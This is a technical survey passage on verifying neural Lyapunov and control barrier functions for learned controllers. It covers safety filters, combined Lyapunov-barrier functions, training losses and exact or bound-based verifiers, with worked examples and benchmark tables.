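*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a ReLU network as the Lyapunov function and splits the problem into the finitely many flat-sided pieces of the state space on which the network is linear. For example, V = |x| equals ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and has two pieces, with slopes 1 and −1. For the cubic system, the condition that V decreases on the right-hand piece is −x + x³ < 0, which holds between 0 and 1. Because V is linear on each piece, the verifier has to bound only the dynamics. Checking that V is positive is even easier, because a linear function on a bounded piece takes its smallest value at a corner.

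Most of the computation goes into finding the pieces, whose number can grow exponentially. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the verification problem is co-NP-complete, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast in every case. In practice, their program listed 6.4 million pieces of a network with eight inputs in under 16 minutes. It also returns a counterexample from every piece that has one, which provides more data for training. In an early training round on the Lorenz system, which has three states, it found 221 violations in 12 seconds.

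The hardest test was a two-joint robot arm with four states and a pretrained neural controller. Hyperlyve checked a finished Lyapunov function for it in 143 seconds, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, another leading verifier, both exceeded the one-hour limit on a graphics processor. The full loop of training and checking took 53 minutes. For a pendulum with a neural controller, the loop took 11 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for the two-stage method. Hyperlyve was slower than Vibecheck on a valid function for the Lorenz system, taking 11.7 seconds against 8.4.

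The largest system in the study is a ten-state model of an epidemic spreading between ten groups, and it has no controller. The loop finished in 77 seconds on this system. The systems with neural controllers have two and four states.

The conditions that Yarbrough and colleagues use do not require trajectories to stay in the box. If one of the arm's joints is at the box's upper angle limit and still turning outwards, the arm's state leaves the box immediately. The proof for the arm therefore covers only the sublevel sets of V that fit inside the box, as with the spiral in the square. Yarbrough and colleagues nevertheless describe the certificate as covering the whole box, and count this as an advantage over methods that certify a sublevel set. The epidemic model's trajectories do stay in its box if the box is the full range of infected fractions, since these cannot leave the interval from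 0 to 1.

### Finished controllers and larger systems

Hyperlyve takes the controller as given, whereas the two-stage method adjusts it until a certificate exists. The difference matters to a regulator, who cannot retrain the finished controller a manufacturer supplies. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, raise this objection to the 2024 method by Yang, Dai and colleagues, and look for forward invariant sets of fixed controllers. They train an invertible network that changes the coordinates of the state space until a simple box looks invariant. They then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that one time step maps the box into itself, and the inverse network to map the box back to a curved set in the original state space. A successful proof establishes invariance but not convergence. The method succeeded on all 45 test systems, while a baseline adapted from related work succeeded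 on none.

The structure of V can also reduce the number of conditions to verify. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use networks that are positive away from the target by construction. After verifying a region, they enlarge it beyond the training box without retraining. They leave higher-dimensional systems to future work.

Limiting how sharply V can bend also tightens the verifier's bounds. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, train networks with a preset Lipschitz constant, which lets them compute explicit bounds on the second and third derivatives of V. Their branch-and-bound program runs on a graphics processor and uses these bounds to speed up verification. They tested the method on six systems, including the cartpole, the planar quadrotor and a robot arm. The certificate allows for a bounded disturbance, so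 it proves only that the state ends up near the target and stays there.

Certifying larger systems becomes manageable when they consist of many similar parts. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reuses certificates for individual parts, so a change doesn't require proving everything again. For a platoon of 50 vehicles, verification took 1,108 seconds on average, while retraining and verifying the full platoon exceeded the four-hour limit. The method relies on the parts interacting in a known pattern, and a single twelve-state quadrotor isn't divided into such parts.

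*SCORE* (2026) replaces formal proof with a statistical certificate for the region of attraction. It relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample.

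## How does a barrier function keep a controller safe?

A barrier function sets an inequality that lets the state move anywhere in the safe set, as long as it slows down enough before the edge. This is enough to keep a car off a wall, for example. The condition on a Lyapunov function is stricter, because the function has to decrease at every state in its region to prove that the system reaches a target.

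### The barrier condition

Let h be a smooth function of the state, and let the safe set be the states where h(x) ≥ 0. Then h is a barrier function for a closed-loop system if, for some α > 0,

dh/dt ≥ −αh

at every state in the safe set and in a region around it. The derivative of e^(αt)h is e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which this condition prevents from being negative. So e^(αt)h never falls below its starting value, which means that

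h(x(t)) ≥ h(x(0))e^(−αt).

If h starts at zero or above, it may approach zero but cannot go below it, so the safe set is forward invariant. With α = 1 and a starting value of 2, h is still at least 0.73 after one second and at least 0.013 after five.

At the edge of the set, where h = 0, the condition reduces to dh/dt ≥ 0. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces this edge condition to Nagumo, who proved in the 1940s that it is necessary and sufficient for forward invariance if the gradient of h is not zero anywhere on the edge. If the gradient is zero there, the condition can hold while the state leaves the set. For example, if dx/dt = −1 and h = x³, the safe set is x ≥ 0 and dh/dt = −3x² is zero at the edge, but the state still crosses into x < 0.

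Later researchers wanted a condition that also applies inside the set, and some required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, so that h could never fall. The condition dh/dt ≥ −αh is less strict. It lets h fall quickly far from the edge, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as the state approaches the edge. Ames and colleagues also give a converse. If some controller keeps a closed, bounded set forward invariant, and the gradient of h is not zero on the set's edge, then h satisfies the condition inside the set, with a suitable increasing function of h in place of αh. The form of the condition therefore excludes no safe set of this kind, and any conservatism comes from the choice of h and α.

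Every certified sublevel set of a Lyapunov function V fits this pattern, with h = ρ − V. Since V decreases there, h rises, which is more than the barrier condition requires. Sign conventions differ between papers; for example, the survey by Dawson and colleagues defines the safe set by h ≤ 0.

### The safety filter

So far the controller has been fixed. For a control-affine system with a set U of permitted inputs, h is a control barrier function if

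sup over u in U of [∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u] ≥ −αh(x).

The supremum is the highest rate of change of h that any permitted input can produce, so the condition requires only one suitable input at each state. The condition doesn't include a controller, so an engineer can verify it before training one, and retraining or replacing the network doesn't invalidate the proof.

The learned controller π proposes an input, and a safety filter changes it as little as possible:

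minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² over u in U, subject to ∇h · f(x) + ∇h · g(x)u ≥ −αh(x).

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, when the limits on the input are linear. It has as many unknowns as the system has inputs, so a computer can solve it at every control step. If there are no input limits, the solution is a formula. Write a = ∇h · f + αh and b = ∇h · g. If a + bπ ≥ 0, the filter leaves the network's input alone. Otherwise it applies

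u = π − (a + bπ)bᵀ/‖b‖²,

which is the nearest input that just satisfies the constraint.

The safe set is forward invariant even if the network is untrained or badly wrong, provided that h is a valid control barrier function, the model is correct and the filtered input varies smoothly enough with the state. But the filter minimizes the change to the input only at the current instant, which is not always best for the task. It also has to run on the machine for as long as the controller does. To certify a network without a filter, an engineer must prove the first inequality, dh/dt ≥ −αh, for the closed loop.

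### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is at distance p from a wall and approaches it at speed v, with an acceleration u between −5 and 5 m/s², so dp/dt = −v and dv/dt = u. The car must keep p ≥ 0, but h = p fails as a barrier function. Its derivative, dh/dt = −v, does not depend on u, so at any given state the controller cannot affect whether the condition dh/dt ≥ −αh holds. At p = 1 m and v = 10 m/s with α = 1, the condition is −10 ≥ −1, which is false for every allowed u. No controller can make the set p ≥ 0 forward invariant, because it contains states from which a crash is unavoidable.

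A valid barrier has to allow for braking. From speed v, full braking stops the car in v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres, which suggests

h = p − v²/10.

Its derivative is dh/dt = −v − (v/5)u = −v(1 + u/5), which contains the input. Under full braking, u = −5, the derivative is exactly zero, so the condition holds wherever h ≥ 0. If the car is moving towards the wall, the barrier condition limits the acceleration to

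u ≤ 5(αh/v − 1).

The table gives this limit at v = 10 m/s, where the stopping distance is 10 m.

| Distance to wall | h | Highest permitted u, α = 1 | Highest permitted u, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 | 5 (no restriction) | 5 (no restriction) |
| 20 m | 10 | 0 | 5 (no restriction) |
| 15 m | 5 | −2.5 | 5 (no restriction) |
| 12 m | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Suppose the network outputs u = 2 at 12 m, with α = 1. Then a = −10 + 2 = −8 and b = −2, so a + bπ = −12, and the formula gives u = 2 − 6 = −4. At 10 m the filter requires full braking, which the car can still do. A larger α makes the filter intervene later and then brake harder. Under the older requirement that dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, the car would have to brake fully whenever it moved towards the wall, even from a kilometre away.

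If the network keeps outputting full acceleration from 12 m, the filter holds dh/dt at −h, so h = 2e^(−t). The car slows down as it approaches the wall, and its speed and distance to the wall both tend to zero. The filter prevents a crash but does not make the car do anything useful.

This barrier has two limitations. First, it rejects some safe states, such as a car 1 m from the wall that is reversing away at 10 m/s, where h = 1 − 10 = −9. Replacing v by zero whenever the car is moving away fixes this, and the safe set then contains exactly the states from which the car can avoid the wall. Second, if a disturbance pushes the car out of the safe set, so that p < v²/10, no permitted input can make h rise while the car is still approaching the wall. Where a barrier condition also holds at states with h < 0, it forces h to rise, so the system returns to the safe set. Ames and colleagues count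 this as a practical advantage. Vertovec and colleagues require the condition only inside the safe set, and the car's barrier meets that weaker definition.

### Safe states that never converge

For the running example, dx/dt = −x + x³, take h = 1 − x². Then

dh/dt = −2x(−x + x³) = 2x²(1 − x²) = 2x²h.

Wherever h ≥ 0, this is at least zero, so the condition holds for any α > 0, and h certifies the closed interval [−1, 1]. The Lyapunov function V = x² certified only the states strictly between −1 and 1, so the barrier adds the two end points, which are rest points. A state that starts at 1 stays there, so it is safe, but it never converges to 0.

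The difference is much greater with another controller, u = −x³. It cancels the dynamics of the original system, dx/dt = x³ + u, so dx/dt = 0 everywhere. The same h is still a valid barrier on [−1, 1] because its value stays constant along every trajectory. But every state stays where it started, so only a trajectory that starts at 0 is at the target.

### A Lyapunov constraint in the same program

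One way to add stability is to put a Lyapunov condition into the safety filter's quadratic program. The two conditions can conflict, so the usual version allows the Lyapunov condition to give way. The survey by Dawson and colleagues writes it as

minimise ‖u‖² + kr
subject to ∇V · (f + gu) + cV ≤ r, r ≥ 0 and ∇h · (f + gu) ≥ −αh,

where c and k are positive constants. The variable r measures how far the input falls short of the Lyapunov condition, and k sets the price of the shortfall. The barrier condition has no such variable, so it always holds. Where r is positive, V may rise, and the proof of convergence no longer applies.

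A controller that combines a Lyapunov function with a barrier can get stuck. Suppose a robot moves on a floor with its velocity as the input, its goal at the origin and V = x² + y². A round pillar of radius 1 stands at (3, 0), so h = (x − 3)² + y² − 1. If the robot reaches (4, 0), on the far side of the pillar from the goal, then h = 0 and the barrier condition is 2uₓ ≥ 0, so the robot may not move left. But V falls only if it does move left. Sideways motion changes neither V nor h at that instant, so the solution with the least effort is u = 0, and the robot stops there for good. Neither the Lyapunov function nor the barrier has this resting point on its own.

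A robot slightly off the line would slide around the pillar. If the obstacle is a long flat wall facing the goal, a robot starting from any of a whole range of positions slides along it to the point nearest the goal and gets stuck, which the survey calls deadlock. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, add that the provable region of attraction for such programs, if there is one, is often much smaller than the certified safe set.

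Some of this difficulty comes from the pillar rather than the program. A controller that steers the robot around the pillar takes it left from some starting positions and right from others. If the controller is continuous, there must be a position in between from which the robot goes neither way. So no continuous controller can bring the robot around the pillar to the goal from every starting position, and no single smooth function can certify both safety and convergence on the whole floor outside the pillar. Either the certificate has to leave out some safe states, or the controller has to switch abruptly.

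### One function for safety and convergence

A control Lyapunov–barrier function replaces the separate Lyapunov and barrier functions with a single function V. V is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. It is at most some level c on the states the user wants to certify, and above c on the unsafe states. At every state other than the goal, some permitted input makes V decrease. If the controller always chooses such an input, a trajectory that starts in a certified state avoids the unsafe states because V can't rise above c, and it reaches the goal because V keeps falling. The controller has only one inequality to satisfy, so the safety and stability conditions can't conflict.

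Dawson, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, trained a network to be such a function. During training, a second network generated inputs to show that the decrease condition could be met. In operation, a quadratic program computed the input, with one constraint for each extreme case of an uncertain parameter such as a drone's mass. They compared this controller in simulation with robust model predictive control, which plans several steps ahead at each step and allows for errors in the model. The table gives results for robust model predictive control at its better setting, a control period of 0.1 seconds.

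| Task | States | Safe runs, combined function | Safe runs, planner | Computing time per step, combined function | Computing time per step, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D quadrotor near the ground | 9 | 100% | 100% | 9.7 ms | 316.2 ms |
| Drone hovering near the ground, with a learned model of the air flow | 6 | 100% | 100% | 13.1 ms | 247.2 ms |
| Segway ducking under an obstacle | 4 | 100% | 21% | 4.4 ms | 214.8 ms |
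| Planar quadrotor among obstacles | 6 | 83% | 53% | 18.6 ms | 276.9 ms |
| Satellite rendezvous | 4 | 100% | 39% | 8.2 ms | 187.3 ms |

For the planar quadrotor, the percentages are the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision. The planner needed more than the available 0.1 seconds to compute each input, so the researchers ran the simulation slower than real time. They also gave it a linearised model, which puts it at a disadvantage on strongly nonlinear tasks. On the 3D quadrotor, where the linear model was adequate, the planner finished closer to the goal than the combined function did, with an average error of 0.10 against 0.46. In a car-tracking task with seven states, the planner's largest error was 0.16, against 1.03 for the combined function.

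These results come from simulation. The researchers trained on sampled states and did not verify the finished functions. On a fine grid over part of the quadrotor's state space, they found violations of up to 0.00019. Using the theory of almost Lyapunov functions, they argue that small, scattered violations cause only brief overshoots, but they accept that good simulations do not replace a proof. In most of the tasks, the program could also relax the decrease condition for a penalty, so a run could continue through a state where the certificate failed. The 83% result on the planar quadrotor shows that a trained function of this kind doesn't always keep the system safe.

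In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that a spacecraft with a controller trained by reinforcement learning reaches its goal region safely. They work in discrete time, using a function V of the spacecraft's state and two levels, one low and one high. V is at most the low level at every starting state and at least the high level at every unsafe state. Wherever V is below the low level and the spacecraft has not reached the goal region, V must fall by at least ε in the next step. If V is never below 0, the low level is 1 and ε is 0.01, the spacecraft reaches the goal within 100 steps. The guarantee covers the journey to the goal region, but the conditions do not require the spacecraft to stay there.

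Mandal and colleagues fix V by hand at the goal and unsafe states, which simple tests on the state identify, and let the network supply the values everywhere else. The condition on unsafe states then holds by construction, so the verifier has fewer conditions to prove. For larger state spaces, they train a series of certificates separately and verify them so that together they cover the whole path to the goal.

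### Formal proofs with limited inputs

Jun Liu's group at the University of Waterloo builds the combined function from a separate barrier and Lyapunov function and proves each step with dReal. The group's papers define the safe set by h ≤ 1, but the steps below keep the earlier convention, h ≥ 0.

A safe set often has several constraints, such as a wall and a speed limit, each with its own function hᵢ ≥ 0. The smallest of these functions describes the set exactly but has corners, where it has no gradient. Liu and Fitzsimmons replace it with a smooth function that is never larger:

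h = −(1/τ) log(Σ e^(−τhᵢ)).

The smooth function differs from the exact edge by at most (log N)/τ, where N is the number of constraints. With five constraints and τ = 4.5, this bound is 0.36, and a larger τ reduces it. If dReal finds a state on the edge where the barrier condition fails, the program adds a flat constraint that excludes that state and tries again. On one two-state example, verification succeeded only after these constraints were added.

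Next, the program needs a Lyapunov function V that is compatible with h. At every state in the set except the target, some input must make V fall. At every state on the edge, a single input must make V fall and h rise. The permitted input that lowers V fastest may be the worst for h, so Liu and Fitzsimmons use Farkas' lemma. By this standard result, if no input satisfies a group of linear inequalities, some weighted sum of them cancels the input and leaves a false statement. For example, if lowering V requires u ≤ −2 and raising h requires u ≥ 1, adding u ≤ −2 to −u ≤ −1 gives 0 ≤ −3. The solver looks for a state on the edge and weights that produce such a contradiction. If it proves that none exist, every state on the edge has an input that both lowers V and raises h.

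The two functions can then be blended into one:

W = (1 − b)V + b(1 − h).

The weight b is 0 well inside the safe set and rises smoothly to 1 at its edge. The program first scales V down so that it is smaller than 1 − h near the edge. After this scaling, any input that makes V fall and h rise also makes W fall, and the set W ≤ 1 is exactly the safe set. The blending is needed because h alone can't serve as a Lyapunov function. In a two-state example, the gradient of h was zero at about (0.13, 0.94), away from the target, so no input could change h there to first order.

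*Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (Liu, 2025) includes the limits of real motors as further inequalities in the same lemma. Each limit adds another weight for the solver to search over. The table compares how long the compatibility proof took with and without limits.

| System | States | Inputs | Without input limits | With input limits |
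|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-state test system | 2 | 1 | 0.42 s | 166 s |
| Power converter | 3 | 2 | 0.59 s | 75 s |

The runs without limits used a 2020 laptop and those with limits used a 16-core server, so the limits probably add more computing time than the table shows. The number of variables alone does not explain the times, since the smaller system took longer. The barrier condition alone took less than 0.1 seconds in every case.

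After these proofs, known formulas turn W into a controller that respects the input limits without optimisation while the system runs. In both examples the certified set was larger than the one from a sum-of-squares design, although Liu shows this in plots and gives no volumes. The Lyapunov functions are quadratic and the barriers come from the formula above, so neither certificate is a neural network. The proofs therefore cover fairly simple functions, on systems with two and three states. The result could still protect a learned controller, because W can supply the constraint in a filter around any network.

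### Obstacles in Zubov's equation

Meng and Liu (2025), in *Towards Learning and Verifying Maximal Lyapunov-Barrier Functions with a Zubov PDE Formulation*, train a network for systems that have no input left to choose, such as a system whose learned controller is already fixed. They aim for the largest possible set, which contains every state that converges to the target without touching an obstacle. This set excludes the states inside an obstacle and every state whose trajectory passes through one.

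Zubov's equation, which gives the region of attraction exactly, can include obstacles if the cost rate rises steeply enough near them that the total cost along a trajectory grows without limit. In one example, the system is dx/dt = −x and the states with |x| ≥ 1 are forbidden. The cost rate is x²/(1 − x²), and its total along the trajectory from x is −½ log(1 − x²). Both grow without limit near ±1. The function W = 1 − e^(−2 × total) maps the total into the range from 0 to 1 and gives W = x², which reaches 1 exactly at the forbidden states. A cost rate of −x² log(1 − x²) also grows without limit near ±1, but its total stays below ½, so W would not rise to 1 at the obstacles.

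For training, Meng and Liu instead multiply the system's velocity by a factor that falls to zero at the edges of obstacles. Each trajectory follows the same path, but one that would have hit an obstacle now stops at its edge and never converges. The safe set of the original system is therefore the ordinary region of attraction of the slowed one, and existing software can learn it. The verifier then checks the network against the original dynamics.

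The tests used an oscillator with one and two round obstacles and a two-state model of a power system with two and four obstacles. For the oscillator, training took about 600 seconds in each case, and verification took 700 seconds with one obstacle and 300 with two. The proven sets were larger than the best set a quadratic function could certify. A thin layer along the edge of the true safe set remained unproven, because W is almost flat there and small errors in the network can change the sign of W's derivative.

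## How are neural barrier functions trained and verified?

A safety filter protects a system only if its barrier function is valid. For the car and the wall, the braking distance gives the barrier h = p − v²/10, but few machines have such a simple formula. Engineers therefore train a neural network, called a neural control barrier function, to compute h from the state. A verifier then has to prove that the trained network satisfies the barrier condition.

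### The usual loss and how it fails

The engineer samples states and labels each one safe or unsafe. Training then minimises the sum of three penalties, averaged over the samples:

safe states: max(0, δ − h)

unsafe states: max(0, δ + h)

derivative: max(0, −αh − max over u in U of ∇h · (f + gu))

The safe-state penalty pushes h above a small margin δ, and the unsafe-state penalty pushes it below −δ. The derivative penalty is positive wherever no permitted input satisfies the barrier condition.

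Vertovec and colleagues use smooth versions of these penalties and add a fourth for the unsafe states where h is highest. They first train the network to separate safe states from unsafe ones, then introduce the derivative penalty and gradually raise its weight. The engineer can also train the controller together with the barrier function, as Zhao, Zeng and colleagues did in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, an early example with a verifier inside the training loop.

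Training can fail by shrinking the safe set. If the derivative penalty applies only where h ≥ 0, the network can reduce it by making h negative at the difficult states. A network that outputs −1 everywhere has no unsafe-state penalty and no derivative penalty. It would also pass formal verification, because "h < 0 or the barrier condition holds" is true at every state, but its safe set is empty. Only the safe-state penalty counteracts this, so the size of the final set depends on how the engineer weights the penalties.

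The labels can also be impossible to satisfy. Suppose an engineer labels every state of the car with p > 0 as safe, including those from which braking can no longer prevent a crash. No function can satisfy all three conditions for these labels, so the trained function violates at least one of them somewhere. Correct labels would avoid this, but the engineer would need to know from which states the car can stay safe forever, which is what the barrier is supposed to determine.

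### Learning from an expert's inputs

Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, get the labels from recorded behaviour. They record the states and inputs while an expert, such as a human pilot or a slow but reliable planner, controls the system safely. They place a small ball around each recorded state and treat the union of the balls as the region to certify. They then sample a thin layer around that region and label those samples unsafe, whether or not they really are. Finally, they look for a function h that is positive at the recorded states and negative in the layer, and that satisfies the barrier condition at each recorded state with the expert's input.

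Using the expert's input removes the search for the best u and makes the condition linear in h. If h is a weighted sum of fixed functions, finding h is then a convex problem.

The guarantee uses the same argument as checking a grid with a margin. The recorded states serve as the grid, and the ball radius is the largest distance to a grid point. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of covering argument as arguably the most popular way to get a one-shot guarantee, but notes that it needs uniformly dense samples. The certified region also can't extend far beyond the states the expert visited.

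### Searching for states where the inputs run out

Simin Liu, Changliu Liu and John Dolan (2022) addressed barrier conditions that no permitted input can satisfy in *Safe Control under Input Limits with Neural Control Barrier Functions*. Their method subtracts a squared network output from the user's constraint. Since a square is never negative, the learned safe set always lies inside the user's set. Training alternates between a critic and a learner. The critic searches the edge of the current safe set for the state where h falls fastest even under the best permitted input. The learner changes the network to reduce that worst case, and an extra term rewards a large set to keep the set from collapsing.

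Suppose the current guess for the car is h = p − v²/20, which assumes twice the real braking power. At 10 m/s the edge of the set is 5 m from the wall, and even full braking gives dh/dt = −10 + 5 = −5, so the critic would report this state or a faster one. The learner can fix this only by increasing the coefficient of v² until it reaches 1/10, where full braking holds h constant.

The main test was a simulated quadcopter balancing a pendulum, with ten states and four inputs. The system stayed safe in nearly 100% of trials. This result is not a proof of safety, because violations may remain even when the critic's search finds no more.

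### The worst future of a known policy

So, Serlin and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function*, avoid labels for safe states altogether. They start from any controller the engineer already has, called the nominal policy, and a function c that is at least zero wherever the user's constraint holds. For the car, c is the distance to the wall. The barrier at a state is the lowest value that c will ever take if the nominal policy runs from there:

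B(x) = min over t ≥ 0 of c(x(t)).

As the policy runs, the remaining future gets shorter, so the minimum over it can't fall. Under the policy's input, dB/dt is therefore at least zero wherever B has a derivative. That input is always permitted and satisfies the barrier condition wherever B ≥ 0, so the conditions can now always be met. An empty safe set is also no longer an easy way to get a low training loss, because the network learns to match the values of B instead of balancing competing penalties.

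Suppose the car's nominal policy is full braking. If the car is approaching the wall, its closest distance to the wall will be p − v²/10, which is the barrier derived from the braking distance. If the car is moving away, its closest distance is its current distance, p, as in the corrected version of that barrier.

A weaker policy gives a smaller safe set. If the policy brakes at only 2.5 m/s², then B = p − v²/5, and a car at 10 m/s is in the set only if it is at least 20 m away. The engineer can build a new policy that always chooses the input that raises B fastest, which for the car is full braking. Computing the barrier of this new policy gives the full safe set.

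So and colleagues tested the method on simulated systems as large as a 16-state model of an F-16 jet, and on two real quadcopters. The theorem applies to the exact function B, but the network only approximates B, so the trained network still needs a verifier.

### Guarantees built into training

Strong and colleagues learn a barrier that needs no separate verification. Their discrete-time method uses sampled state transitions and an upper bound L on how fast the dynamics can vary between nearby states and inputs, and it does not need a model.

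The sampled states become the corners of a mesh of simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. The barrier is linear on each simplex, so its values at the corners determine it everywhere. Such a function is also a ReLU network, but the program chooses the corner values directly instead of the network's weights. At every corner x of simplex i, some sampled input must give a next state x⁺ with

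h(x⁺) > γᵢh(x) + bLcᵢ,

where b limits the slope of h and cᵢ is the width of the simplex. The last term covers everything that could happen between the corners. For example, with b = 1, L = 2 and a simplex 0.05 wide, the next value must exceed γᵢh(x) by 0.1.

The program chooses the factor γᵢ ≥ 0 separately for each simplex. Where h is positive, a small γᵢ allows h to drop far in one step without becoming negative. Where h is negative, a large γᵢ makes the condition easy to meet, so unsafe states do not restrict the barrier. The program first allows violations at the corners and reduces them until none remain, then enlarges the safe set. The resulting set is valid but can be empty. Because the margin depends on the width of each simplex, the samples have to be dense only where the condition is nearly violated.

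The margin requires the state to move strictly inwards from every point on the edge, so the method could not certify the interval from −1 to 1 for a discrete-time version of dx/dt = −x + x³, where both end points are rest points. In tests with two state variables, the safe set for a nonlinear system without inputs was larger than the largest sublevel set of V = x² + y², and the safe set for a linear system with inputs came close to the largest possible set. Building the mesh is hard beyond about six dimensions with standard methods, though Strong and colleagues cite newer ones that reach 17. The guarantee also requires L to be a true upper limit, and an estimate from data could be too low.

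In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that a valid barrier already exists and build the guarantee into the controller. They make the safety correction the last layer of the network, so training adjusts the controller and α together. With an ordinary safety filter, the network is trained without the correction, and the engineer has to choose α by hand.

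The layer keeps the network's input if it satisfies the barrier condition and the input limits. Otherwise it computes candidate corrections, each of which makes one or more constraints hold with equality. It discards the candidates that break another constraint and applies the remaining one nearest to the network's input. For a drone with four inputs, eight input limits and one barrier condition, the layer would compute 135 candidates, compared with 255 in the group's earlier design, and no quadratic program has to run during flight. The controller can jump between candidates, but the safe set stays forward invariant because if two inputs satisfy a linear condition at a state, so does any weighted average of them.

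In a test on a point whose velocity is the input, this design and its predecessor had the lowest average cost and no violations of the trained constraints. A plain network broke some constraints, and an ordinary filter with a fixed α had a higher cost and ran more slowly.

The proof assumes that some permitted input always satisfies the learned condition, but a valid barrier does not guarantee this for every α that training might produce. For the car approaching the wall, full braking holds h constant and no input can raise it. If the learned multiplier became negative at a state with h > 0, the condition would require h to rise, so no input could satisfy it.

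### Exact checks for ReLU barriers

If h is a ReLU network, it is piecewise linear, with a constant gradient w on each piece, so the boundary of the safe set consists of flat facets. By Nagumo's condition, a verifier needs to check only the states on these facets, where some permitted input u must satisfy w · (f + gu) ≥ 0. The theorem for smooth barriers does not apply where pieces meet, because h has no gradient there.

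*Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of Nagumo's theorem for sets with corners. The program lists the linear pieces of the network that the set's edge passes through, then solves an optimisation problem for each piece and for each group of pieces that meet on the edge.

Skipping the groups can lead to a false proof. Suppose dx/dt = u and dy/dt = −u − 1, with u between −2 and 2, and the safe set is the states where x and y are both at least zero. This is the set where h = min(x, y) = x − ReLU(x − y) is nonnegative. Away from the corner, u = 1 keeps the state inside on the edge x = 0, and u = −1 does so on the edge y = 0. At the corner, keeping x nonnegative requires u ≥ 0 and keeping y nonnegative requires u ≤ −1, so no input works. The set can't be invariant, because x + y falls at a rate of 1 whatever the input is.

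The number of groups can grow exponentially with the number of pieces that meet at a point. Ten pieces form 1,023 groups. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) proves that the groups are unnecessary when the system has no input left to choose, for example because its learned controller is already in place. The velocity is then a single continuous function of the state, so if it satisfies the condition along each facet, it also does so at the corners, and ten pieces need at most ten checks.

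The program finds one piece on the edge by repeatedly halving the line between a safe state and an unsafe one. It then moves to neighbouring pieces through the faces that the edge crosses, until it finds no new ones. This reaches every piece on the edge if the edge is connected. On each piece, an optimiser looks for a violation, and if it finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists.

The tests covered 24 networks on four systems. The program proved 17 barriers valid and disproved the other seven. The 2023 method, which can't disprove a barrier, verified five and was inconclusive or crashed on the rest. Those five results depend on a solver having found the true optimum of every nonlinear problem. The table shows the largest network with two hidden layers for each system.

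| System | States | Units per layer | Result | Time, Ren and colleagues | Time, 2023 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 96, 96 | Disproved | 774 s | 1,645 s, inconclusive |
| Complex | 3 | 96, 96 | Proved | 19,686 s | Crashed |
| Linear4d | 4 | 24, 24 | Disproved | 22,571 s | Crashed |
| Decay | 6 | 12, 12 | Disproved | 31,113 s | Crashed |

The six-state check took more than eight hours for a network with only 24 hidden units. Training a network with fewer pieces to check is another way to save time. *SEEV* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) adds a training term that reduces the number of pieces along the edge of the safe set. Its verifier also tries fast approximate bounds on each piece to avoid some of the computation of an exact check. The resulting barriers were much faster to verify and, according to the paper, no worse in quality.

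### Keeping the state in the derivative bound

Other verifiers work with boxes of states, so they don't have to list the network's linear pieces. In a given box, some ReLUs are always on or always off, and the rest may have slope 0 or 1, so the verifier can compute only a range for each entry of the gradient. The simplest way to bound the derivative of h is to multiply the range of the gradient by the range of the velocity, but this brings back the dependency problem. For example, if the gradient is (1, −1) and both velocity components equal x₁, which lies between 0 and 1, then the true derivative of h is x₁ − x₁ = 0, but the ranges alone give anything from −1 to 1.

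*Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the whole expression linear in the state, so terms like these cancel. Its verifier can fail to prove that a valid barrier is valid, but it does not have to enumerate pieces. Li and colleagues point out that such pipelines rely on the structure of one kind of certificate, so they are harder to transfer to other kinds than a general verifier is.

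Ren and colleagues object that this approach is not rigorous enough to prove invariance because it treats the ReLU's derivative as a step function, although no derivative exists at the kink. In the corner example, a verifier can avoid the problem by letting each undecided slope take any value from 0 to 1 and requiring a single control input that works for all of these values across the box.

Bounds on boxes can also guide training. In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2024), Wang, Knoedler and colleagues run a branch-and-bound verifier inside the training loop, as Shi and colleagues did for Lyapunov functions.

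### Linear bounds on the gradient

Vertovec and colleagues extended linear bounds to the gradients of networks with smooth units such as tanh. Their verifier works on one simplex of states at a time. It tries to prove that every state in the user's allowed region either has h < 0 or satisfies the barrier condition, and that every state outside that region has h < 0.

The verifier first bounds h by standard linear bound propagation. The gradient of h is a product of one matrix per layer, and each matrix contains the layer's weights and the slopes of its units. The slope of tanh at y is 1 − tanh²(y), which the verifier encloses between two parallel lines. For y between 1 and 2, the slope falls from 0.420 to 0.071. The upper line is the chord between these end points, and the lower line is a tangent to the curve, about 0.065 below the chord. A constant range would be 0.349 wide, more than five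 times the gap between the lines.

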